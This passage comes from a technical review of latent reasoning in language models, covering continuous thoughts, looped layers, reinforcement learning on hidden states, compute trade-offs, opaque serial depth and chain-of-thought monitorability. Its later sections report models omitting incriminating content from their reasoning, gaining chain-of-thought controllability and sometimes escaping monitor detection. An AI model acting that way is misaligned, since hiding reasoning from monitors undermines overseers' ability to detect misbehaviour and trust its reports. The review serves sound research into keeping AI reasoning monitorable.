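where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Take a thought with one entry and $\sigma = 0.2$. The model computes 1.0, noise changes it to 1.2, and the attempt succeeds. If training moves the model's own output to 1.1, the density at 1.2 rises by a factor of about 1.45. GRPO can therefore reinforce a successful thought much as it would a word, by moving the model's output towards it.

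Özeren and Assenmacher tried two approaches without such noise on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with six thoughts. The first was GRPO with the thoughts left out of the calculation. In the second, called Latent RL, they added a part to the network that learned to predict from each thought whether the answer would be correct, then trained the model to produce thoughts with higher predictions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

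| Training | GSM8K, within four attempts | MATH-500, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 76.0 | 22.0 |
| Written steps, then GRPO | 82.5 | 38.7 |
| Coconut | 29.9 | 8.5 |
| Coconut, then GRPO | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coconut, then Latent RL | 30.1 | 8.4 |

Neither GRPO nor latent RL helped much. GRPO had no written steps to reinforce before the answer, and the model couldn't learn to reason for longer because the number of thoughts was fixed. Latent RL was unstable. Freezing the predictor made training smoother, but the model then learned to produce thoughts that the predictor scored too highly, and its accuracy didn't improve.

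Later work had more success with noise. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zheng and Lee (2026) found that GRPO clearly improved Coconut with the right amount of noise. It gave no stable benefit with SIM-CoT, even though that method started from a higher score. They think SIM-CoT's step-level supervision ties thoughts too tightly to one written solution, leaving little room to explore others. Their own method trains the model to produce a range of possible vectors for each thought and rewards thoughts whose decoded steps are consistent with one another. It improved accuracy by 4.1 per cent over earlier methods with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

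*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) puts the randomness in the network instead of the thoughts. For each attempt at a problem, it switches off a different random set of units and keeps them off for all the thoughts in that attempt. Coconut's score on GSM8K rose from 27.3 to 29.0 per cent, which means it solved about 23 more of the 1,319 test problems. This shows that GRPO can work on raw hidden states, but the gain is small.

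The strongest results come from soft tokens, where noise changes the weight of each word in the blend. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) identifies a flaw in the usual way of doing this. For a word whose log-probability received noise $\Delta$, in an attempt with advantage $A$ (how far its score was above average), the update is proportional to

$$A\left(1 - e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

If the attempt succeeded with $A = 1$ but the noise was −0.5, the result is about −0.65, so training makes the word less probable. Latent-GRPO shifts all the noise to be positive, so the updates go in the right direction. The shift doesn't change the blend, because only differences between the words' scores affect their weights.

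A second problem arises when correct attempts start differently. In the sum-and-product problem, one attempt might start from 3 and another from 7. Rewarding both first thoughts pulls the model towards a blend of the two, which may not lead to a correct answer. Latent-GRPO therefore uses only one of the correct attempts to update the first thought. It also excludes attempts that reach the length limit.

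With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Latent-GRPO averaged 41.7 per cent on four hard maths and science tests, against 37.5 for GRPO on written steps, and its reasoning was less than a third as long. An earlier method for soft tokens scored 24.4, which was below the same latent model's score before reinforcement learning. Latent-GRPO still needs supervised training on latent reasoning first, and the comparison started from a model without the extensive reasoning training that leading models receive. *DLaR* (2026) refines the noise further by adding less of it when the model is more confident.

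*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* applies GRPO only to the written words and the markers that switch latent reasoning on and off. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.7 to 79.3 per cent, close to the 80.6 of a model fine-tuned on written steps. Another run, which the paper analyses in more detail, scored 72.6. Özeren and Assenmacher's version of GRPO also skipped the thoughts, but this model writes about 1,700 tokens per problem, which gives the rewards plenty of text to act on. The researchers sent no training signal back through the latent passes because the full record of several attempts didn't fit in GPU memory. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from better writing and better decisions about when to switch.

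### Loops can drift or settle on a wrong answer

Looped models avoid these obstacles because they still predict ordinary words. They can process all positions of a training text in parallel on each pass through the loop, the text supplies the targets, and GRPO can use the words' probabilities. This may be why looping has been used in larger training runs, such as those for Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini, sooner than continuous thoughts have.

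The weakness of looped models is that small faults can build up over many passes. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that Ouro-1.4B, which normally runs four loops, solved 75.2 per cent of GSM8K problems with four loops but only 58.2 per cent with eight. They traced the cause by training one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers.

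The most important factor was where the layer normalises its state (rescales it to a standard size). Many transformers normalise only the input to each operation and then add the result to the existing state. Nothing limits the state's size, so it grows with every pass until the later layers can no longer use it. Normalising after the addition keeps the state bounded, but the state often settles at a value that gives a wrong answer.

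Yang and colleagues found that adding layers before and after the loop and penalising large changes between passes both made little difference. Varying the number of passes during training, as Huginn's developers did, helped much more, but it didn't stop the drift completely, and too wide a range sometimes prevented the model from learning to add at all.

Ideally, the state settles on a correct answer and returns to it after a small disturbance. The rule from the sum-and-product problem, which replaces $x$ with 10 − 21/x, leaves both 7 and 3 unchanged, but after a small disturbance it returns only to 7. Starting from 7.1, it gives 7.04 and then 7.02, so the error shrinks. Starting from 3.1, it gives 3.23, 3.49 and 3.98, so the error grows. Errors shrink only where the rule's slope is between −1 and 1, and the slope is 0.43 at 7 and 2.33 at 3.

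For a vector, a matrix called the Jacobian $J$ replaces the slope. It records how each entry of the next state responds to a small change in each entry of the current one. Errors near a settled state die out if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Computing the spectral radius exactly would take too long, so Yang and colleagues' method, STARS, quickly estimates the direction $v$ that the loop stretches most and adds a penalty of $\lVert Jv \rVert^2$ to the training loss. STARS also varies the number of passes.

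On the addition task, accuracy then stayed at 100 per cent no matter how many passes the model ran. The table shows Ouro-1.4B's average percentage accuracy on five maths tests.

| Training | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS improved the best score, but the score still fell between four and eight loops, by about half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, and eight loops were still worse than two. STARS trained the model on runs of up to 16 loops, so eight was within the training range. InfiLoop kept its solutions over far more passes by moving only part of the way to each new state, but it solves puzzles with one right answer and doesn't generate text.

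### What written steps get for free

Human text includes many worked solutions, so a pretrained model can write useful steps before anyone trains it to reason. The Qwen model that produced nonsense after one latent step solved 57.0 per cent of GSM8K problems when it reasoned in words and the prompt included one example of the required format. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to start from, and written reasoning provides them immediately. A model usually has to learn to reason in continuous thoughts before reinforcement learning can start, and the training data is usually written solutions.

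Written steps also work with existing software. Programs such as vLLM, which many developers use to run language models quickly, are built to produce a token on each pass. The *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* team couldn't use text-only generation for its training attempts because it would have skipped the latent steps and trained the model on a different computation from the one it performs in use. The team had to run every latent step as its own forward pass, on eight GPUs, with five attempts per question.

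## How do the gains compare with written reasoning at equal cost?

Latent reasoning usually gives an answer sooner than written reasoning, but often by doing more computation. With a 3-billion-parameter model, one latent method now scores within two points of written reasoning on grade-school maths in about half the time. Looped models perform well for the amount of memory they use. But in the most careful comparison so far, ordinary models predicted text better when both were trained with the same amount of computation. It is still unclear whether looping makes up for this on reasoning tasks.

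### What a token count leaves out

A fair comparison would give both methods the same training data, total computation, waiting time and memory. Few comparisons match all four, because a method that uses less of one often uses more of another.

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) introduce LOTUS in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. LOTUS puts 150 empty positions between the question and the answer and runs the whole model over them six times. In training, the model learns to predict the matching token of a written solution at each position. They timed LOTUS on Llama 3.2 3B, one problem at a time on a single GPU.

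| | Written CoT | CODI | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Time spent reasoning | 339 ms | 88 ms | 133 ms |
| Total time per problem | 384 ms | 135 ms | 181 ms |
| Reasoning passes in sequence | about 23 | 6 | 6 |
| Positions computed while reasoning | about 23 | 6 | 900 |

The figure of 23 is an estimate, from dividing the time for the written steps by the 15 milliseconds that CODI takes per pass.

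LOTUS computes roughly 40 times as many positions as written reasoning does, but a token count misses this because LOTUS writes no reasoning tokens. It still finishes sooner because a GPU working on one problem at a time is mostly idle and can compute 150 positions in little more time than one. Someone running a model at home gets that speed at no extra cost. A company serving many users at once would use the idle capacity for other requests, so the extra computation would probably cost it money.

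The speed-up also depends on how wordy the written steps are. LOTUS reasoned 2.5 times as fast as written CoT when the written solutions were equations and 6.9 times as fast when they were full sentences, though its own reasoning time was nearly the same in both cases. Published speed-ups for similar methods vary just as much. In *LoRi* (2026), five latent steps were 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.1 times as fast with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), CODI was only 2.0 times as fast as written reasoning, with 94 per cent of its accuracy. In the same test, PCCoT, which revises its latent vectors in parallel, was 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning, with 91 per cent of its accuracy.

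Using the time a latent method saves for more latent thoughts doesn't always improve accuracy. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the number of Coconut's thoughts from 6 to 21. The speed-up fell from 3.14× to 1.38×, while accuracy stayed at 32.65 per cent.

### The break-even point for a looped model

If a model runs 60 per cent of its layers three times and the rest once, each token takes 0.4 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 times as much computation as it would with every layer run once. Looping therefore saves computation only if the model needs fewer than 1/2.2, or about 45 per cent, as many tokens. A chain of 1,000 tokens would have to shrink to at most 454.

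The same sum works for real models, if every layer counts equally.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers applied per token | Cost per token | Must use fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 | 2.0 | 50% of the tokens |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 48 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Ouro, four passes | all, once | all, four times | 4.0 | 25% |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 8 | 132 | 16.5 | 6% |

These figures assume that both versions answer equally well, which an eight-layer Huginn without loops certainly would not. They test whether looping saves computation, and a looped model that doesn't save any can still be worth using for its accuracy.

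The prompt makes the target harder to reach, because it goes through the loops too. With a prompt of 500 tokens and a chain of 1,000, the ordinary model computes 1,500 positions. At 2.2 passes each, the looped model can process only 681 positions with the same computation, which leaves 181 for its reasoning. If the prompt is longer than about 830 tokens and the ordinary model's chain is still 1,000, the looped model uses all of that computation before it starts to answer. Looping the prompt increases computation more than waiting time, because a model processes its prompt in parallel.

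Most looped models cache separate keys and values for every loop, so each token also takes 2.2 times as much cache memory. Even if the chain shrinks to 454 tokens, the cache for this example is about 40 per cent larger than the ordinary model's.

*LoopCoder-v2* avoids most of the extra waiting and memory that looping requires. Later loops reuse the first loop's cache and add only their own 64-token window. Each token also begins its second loop from the previous token's first-loop result instead of its own, so the two loops can run at the same time. Each added loop still requires more arithmetic.

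### Where LoopCoder-v2 stops improving

LoopCoder-v2 compares four 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four loops, each trained on 18 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned identically. The scores are percentages.

| Loops | Average of ten tests | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 64.4 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 22.4 | 24.5 |

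Adding a second loop greatly improved the results, but adding a third made them worse than with one loop. The four models had equal data and storage, but the two-loop model did about twice as much computation per token in training. The experiment didn't include an ordinary model with that much computation, so it can't show that looping was the best use of it.

The developers attribute this to the shift between tokens. They argue that starting from a neighbouring token's state does about the same damage at every loop, while the benefit of each further loop shrinks. The explanation is plausible, but the measurements behind it are weak. They calculate that the damage is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but they measure damage as a distance between hidden states and benefit as a change in the model's predictions. These have no common unit, and a change in predictions is not necessarily an improvement.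 The limit of two loops may well be specific to this design, since the research version of Inkling 2 Mini kept improving up to five passes.

Writing out the steps helped more than looping did. A version of the two-loop model that also wrote a chain of thought scored 62.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, 26.9 points more than without one, while the second loop had added 8.0 points.

### What an extra loop is worth

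Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept depth fixed to isolate the cost of sharing weights. Every model applied 20 layers per token, but some used 16 different layers in the middle and others repeated a block of eight, four or two. They fitted 116 training runs with an effective parameter count of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

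where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the repeated block, and $r$ is the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers. If it were 0, repeating would add nothing. The fit gave 0.46.

Four passes through a block therefore help as much as making it $4^{0.46}$, or about 1.9, times as large, but take four times the computation. In one example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. In a run with about 20 times the largest computation budget of the other runs, the four-pass model still trailed the ordinary model by about as much as it had in those runs.

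The exponent depends on the training method. Truncated backpropagation, which Huginn also used, lowered it to 0.38, while a richer connection between passes raised it to 0.65. The result also concerns text prediction. On maths word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference at the sizes they could train, so it remains unclear how much a loop helps with reasoning.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, reach a more favourable result on a different question, how to use extra computation when the model can't get any bigger. They found that it should go into both more loops and more text. By their fit, the best use of ten times the computation is about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. At 140 million parameters, models with looping scored slightly lower than those without it at the smallest budget, 7.6 against 7.9 on a collection of language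 tests, and higher at the largest, 16.2 against 15.0.

The two studies are compatible. Once a small model has been trained on a lot of text, more text helps little, so looping becomes the better use of computation. A larger model might be better still, but *Parcae* keeps model size fixed, as a phone or laptop might require. In that paper's tests, extra loops at answer time stopped helping at around the number used in training.

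The gains from extra passes probably have a limit. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted formulas to results from models with up to eight passes, then used them to predict results for 16. A formula in which the benefit levels off had an average error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power law from the fixed-depth study and 0.257 for a formula that counts every pass as new parameters. The limit is higher in mixture-of-experts models, where each pass can send a token through different sub-networks. At equal training computation, the paper's looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, though it needed more computation to run.

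Without a stabilising technique, extra computation can also make a model worse. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model of about 100 million parameters ran its layers three times without one, and its perplexity rose from 26.3 to 27.6.

"Equal cost" can also mean equal training time. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) halved the number of stored layers in a 30-billion-parameter design and ran each one twice. This freed memory, which let each GPU process larger batches more efficiently, and they used the time saved to train a wider model. The resulting model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and trains in about the same time as the original, although its layers do roughly 1.4 times as much arithmetic. Gao and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms the original. This helps a developer who rents GPUs by the hour, but the finished model also has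 to do the extra arithmetic for every token it generates.

### Several methods on one base model

Fan and colleagues also compared latent methods across three model sizes, all with the same training problems. These are GSM8K scores in per cent.

| Base model | Written CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
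| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

CODI goes from matching written reasoning to trailing it by almost 11 points. On three other arithmetic tests, however, its 3B version averaged 62.1 per cent, the same as written reasoning, so the gap may grow only on problems like those in training.

The older methods may do worse partly because they use too little computation. When Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS with six positions instead of 150, it scored 49.7 per cent, and with 30 positions it scored 67.5 per cent. Coconut gained nothing from a longer sequence of thoughts, so it seems to matter whether the extra positions are computed in parallel and have a written target.

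Independent tests are less favourable. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, trained four methods on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and then varied the number of latent steps. With no latent steps, the Llama version of CODI still solved about 30 per cent of GSM8K problems. On ProsQA, removing the latent steps again made almost no difference, except to CoLaR, which trains each latent thought to match an average of several tokens' vectors and whose accuracy fell to about chance.

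Aswal and colleagues' pause-token model is a better control because it keeps the training schedule and removes only the feedback. On arithmetic it scored about 9 points below Coconut, which was 6 points below written reasoning. Feeding hidden states back therefore added about 9 points there, but it requires passes to run one after another. On ProsQA, where written reasoning scored only 79.0 per cent, the pause-token model came within 3 points of Coconut with less waiting, and the two margins of error overlap slightly.

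A training curriculum isn't always enough on its own. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model trained on gradually harder graph searches without continuous thoughts scored only 49.0.

### Results by task and size, and the missing tests

For small logic puzzles, the option that uses the least compute is often to train a model on written steps and have it answer without any. For short arithmetic, latent vectors save time with little loss of accuracy in models of up to 3 billion parameters, provided the method gives the vectors enough capacity and trains them toward a written target. Loops suit devices with little memory and tasks that depend more on taking several steps than on knowing many facts. On hard coding problems, written steps improved results far more than a second loop did.

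The written chains in the LOTUS tests were also short, at about 23 tokens for equations and 66 for sentences by the same estimate. Leading reasoning models write thousands of tokens. No published test appears to compare continuous thoughts with chains that long in frontier-scale models.

The equivalent test for loops is also missing. It would require training a looped and an ordinary frontier model with equal computation, using reinforcement learning to teach both to write long chains of reasoning, and comparing their accuracy at the same cost per answer on a fully loaded server. Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling 2 Mini with an unlooped version comes closest, but Inkling 2 Mini has only 26.4 billion parameters.

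## How much unwritten reasoning can a model do, and how is it measured?

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning in two ways. They can calculate from a model's design how long a chain of computation it can run before it must produce readable text, or they can test which problems it solves without writing any steps. The maximum chain length has grown slowly in ordinary models but would increase sharply if they reasoned in continuous thoughts. Test performance has improved quickly. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but no public evidence settles whether repeated layers are the reason.

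### The longest chain between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable text. They treat the network as a circuit of gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They count gates rather than layers because "layer" has no fixed meaning and some layers do more steps in sequence than others.

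A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes two steps because each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition.

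Different circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input could make a very long computation look shallow.

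Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds, each calculated from one circuit that works. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion one, at the longest text each supports. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to the larger figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in seconds, but these are about 28 per cent higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

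With that program, they got 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. The comparison is loose because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and they measured it on 512 tokens, so its use of experts may not be the main cause of the difference.

### Which text counts as readable

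The result depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to whoever does the calculation, but they suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The second is how the model learned to produce the text, since a model that learned to write by imitating people will probably use words in roughly their usual sense, unless later training put strong pressure on it to use them differently.

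*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the second test into a fixed rule. Under this rule, a model's output counts as readable only if it comes from pretraining on material that people can understand, which includes code, images and audio as well as prose. Virtually every token must have got its meaning from that pretraining, and developers must not have changed the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. The training signal also must not flow back through the tokens, as it does through Coconut's thoughts.

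Abstract tokens fail under this rule because they start with no human meaning. Continuous thoughts and soft tokens fail too. The full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary words alongside its vectors, but it also fails because its feedback opens a second route from token to token that bypasses the text. The rule counts that route even though the feedback doesn't lengthen the model's longest chain of computation overall.

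The rule counts an ordinary written chain of thought as readable even after reinforcement learning with heavy penalties for length, and even if it has become gibberish. Redwood Research chose this so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts, from the design, the training plan and the intended use.

### The depth of a 60-layer model

For a standard transformer with $N$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and a context of $T$ tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

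$$\text{depth} \approx N\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, as in the tiny network. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds, because 8,192 is 2¹³. A layer adds up numbers across the width of its vectors several times, and attention also adds across all the positions in the text.

In a model with 60 layers, 8,192 entries and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The table shows how the total changes with the reasoning method.

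| System | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer once, with a written chain of any length | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Middle 30 layers run three times | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| All layers run three times | 180 × 86 | 15,480 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

A longer written chain of thought doesn't increase the depth of a model's unwritten reasoning, because the count restarts at every word. The same is true when agents store notes as text or send each other written messages. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model can save vectors and read them back in later sessions, its layers, width and context length don't limit the depth.

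Making an ordinary model bigger adds few steps. Doubling the width of the 60-layer model adds 240, less than 5 per cent, and doubling its context adds 60. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight model that writes its reasoning in words exceeds 17,000 steps, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

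By this measure, the looped version with 15,480 steps is still within the range of existing models. Looping is hard to classify because two passes through 60 layers give about the same depth as one pass through 120, but Redwood also estimates that a doubling equals years of the growth seen in ordinary models. By contrast, a thousand continuous thoughts reach about 300 times the depth of the deepest open-weight model.

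### What depth misses

Opaque serial depth describes how much serial reasoning a model's design permits without written steps, and two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much of this reasoning they actually do. Training can improve a model's unwritten reasoning without adding layers, and so can filler tokens, which add parallel computation but no serial depth.

Depth also doesn't account for how much computation each step does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it contains long sequences of very small computations, which Redwood Research regards as a flaw in the definition. Kimi K3 is also deep for its number of layers, but Redwood thinks its high depth reflects something real and somewhat concerning, because K3 has recurrent layers, which carry a running memory from one token to the next.

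A low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that the readable parts explain anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a readable token is only a snapshot of the computation. Written chains often do explain the reasoning, because models learned from people who explained theirs. A text diffusion model can have the same opaque depth, since each of its drafts consists of tokens, but those drafts can still explain nothing.

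Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and the student may inherit some of the teacher's dangers even if it has less depth. Redwood therefore suggests that developers disclose when the teacher has high depth. The measure also does not change when a group of models that already reason through deep loops switches from exchanging messages in language to exchanging vectors.

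### Testing a model that may not write

The more direct approach is to measure no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing any steps. Researchers often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems at the limit of the model's ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how much models can reason without written steps when it tests them before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working when those problems would take a student who does well in maths competitions about 40 minutes.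 No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

That is nearly a sevenfold rise, but it doesn't imply that Astra's hidden chain of computation is seven times as long. The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and they don't convert into steps of computation. A student may spend most of 40 minutes looking for the right idea, while a model that recognises the type of problem from training may need only a short calculation.

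No-CoT scores may understate what a model can do if the test doesn't include filler, or overstate it if the model writes out its reasoning when it isn't supposed to.

### What makes models better at it

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how training and design affect unwritten reasoning. Monitorability here means how well an observer can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether an action will cause harm. The study uses two stand-ins for monitorability. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing a chain of thought, and CoT controllability is its ability to shape what it writes there, such as by leaving something out when told to.

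No-CoT capability rises when the base model, before any later training, has lower perplexity (predicts text better). Some architecture changes also raise it. Controllability can instead increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

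The link with perplexity makes sense because much of the human writing used in pretraining leaves out intermediate steps. If a textbook says that two numbers have a sum of 10 and a product of 21, then states that they are 3 and 7, a model must work out the "3" in a single forward pass to predict it. A model that gets better at predicting such passages is therefore getting better at unwritten reasoning.

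draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT capability of the models later built from it, and asks all the leading labs to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation of this kind can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more data. For a developer the distinction may not matter much, since lower perplexity is what pretraining aims for. If the relationship holds, unwritten reasoning will keep improving even in models that never loop a layer.

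Controllability also matters because a model that can't solve hard problems without writing could still leave out the parts that would interest a monitor. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. According to 凤凰网, AISI has since found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

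### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The claim that Astra repeats some of its layers comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which relied on an unnamed source. The article linked the technique, called recurrent depth, to better performance and less visible reasoning. Fortune adds that OpenAI used it in only part of the architecture. Later coverage, such as Tech Brew's, repeats The Information's account without a second source.

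Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is compatible with that report, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is no deeper than one that runs 120 layers once. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, so the statement doesn't give Astra's absolute depth. But it makes it unlikely that Astra chains hundreds of unreadable passes, as a model with continuous thoughts could. Doubling the depth would still be a large change by the standards of recent open-weight models.

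OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, "across most output token lengths", which suggests that shorter output isn't the only reason Astra is harder to monitor.

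Such results usually come from tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and tries to infer something the testers already know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds, which Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. In the first, the monitor has to tell whether the testers altered the prompt, for example by adding a hint. In the second, it has to work out how the model reached a correct answer. In the third, it has to predict some property of the final response. A model can score worse on these tests because it does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or because it writes selectively.

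OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains signs of the second. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, but Astra could sometimes escape detection under adversarial conditions.

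OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is good news if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if they came partly from reading the chains of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it writes down less of its reasoning.

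Redwood Research says the reason for the fall is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's lifecycle study suggests other possible causes. Better pretraining would also raise no-CoT capability, and the study links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, so much of the jump to 60.9 per cent may be unrelated to loops. Separating these effects would require comparing Astra with a version trained the same way but without repeated layers, and no such comparison is public.

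Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his co-authors had already asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to report changes of this kind. OpenAI did report the drop in monitorability, but a figure for the opaque serial depth of Astra and Sol would show how much the architecture had changed and reveal little else about it.

### Inkling 2 Mini as an open comparison

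Thinking Machines ran the kind of test that is missing for Astra. It varied the number of passes in the research version of its looped model Inkling 2 Mini, changing the model's depth but not its weights. The no-CoT time horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three.

Going from one pass to three made the horizon about 2.3 times as long. If the research version loops half of its 24 layers, as Inkling 2 Mini does, this change also doubled the number of layers applied, from 24 to 48. Even the 2.3-fold increase may overstate what looping adds, as the model's one-pass coding scores did.

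This is evidence that looping by itself increases unwritten reasoning, but looping doesn't seem to fully explain Astra's result. A similar gain would raise the earlier best from 6 minutes to about 14, well short of 40. This estimate is very rough because the two horizons come from different tests and a much larger model might use its loops better. The gap between 37 seconds and 40 minutes is stronger evidence, because both models reportedly loop, so most of the gap probably comes from size and training.

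The research version's score on a test of serial reasoning kept improving with more loops, up to ten, which is twice the maximum used in its training. Many other looped models stop improving, or get worse, at around their training depth. A user of an open-weight model like this one could therefore increase its opaque serial depth after release, which is a reason to report the largest depth at which a model still works well, as well as the default.

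The lab found that the chain of thought got shorter with more loops but stayed legible, and the model showed no upward trend on tests of sabotage by AI agents. However, a shorter chain can be clear about the steps it contains and still leave out more of the reasoning, which the model does in its hidden states. The sabotage result also comes from a small model, whose 37-second horizon leaves it little room to plan anything complicated without writing it down.

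## Is readable reasoning worth keeping, and can anything replace it?

Readable reasoning is worth keeping for as long as it lasts, because it can expose misbehaviour that a model's actions alone would not. It has never been a complete record of how a model reaches its answers, and new architectures are only part of the reason it is becoming less informative. Tools for reading hidden states can recover some of what the text would have shown, but most of the detailed evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The dispute over Astra is mainly about whether a small step towards hidden reasoning makes larger ones more likely.

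### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping written reasoning. Its 41 authors include people on both sides of the later dispute: Pachocki of OpenAI, and two of Astra's sharpest critics, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

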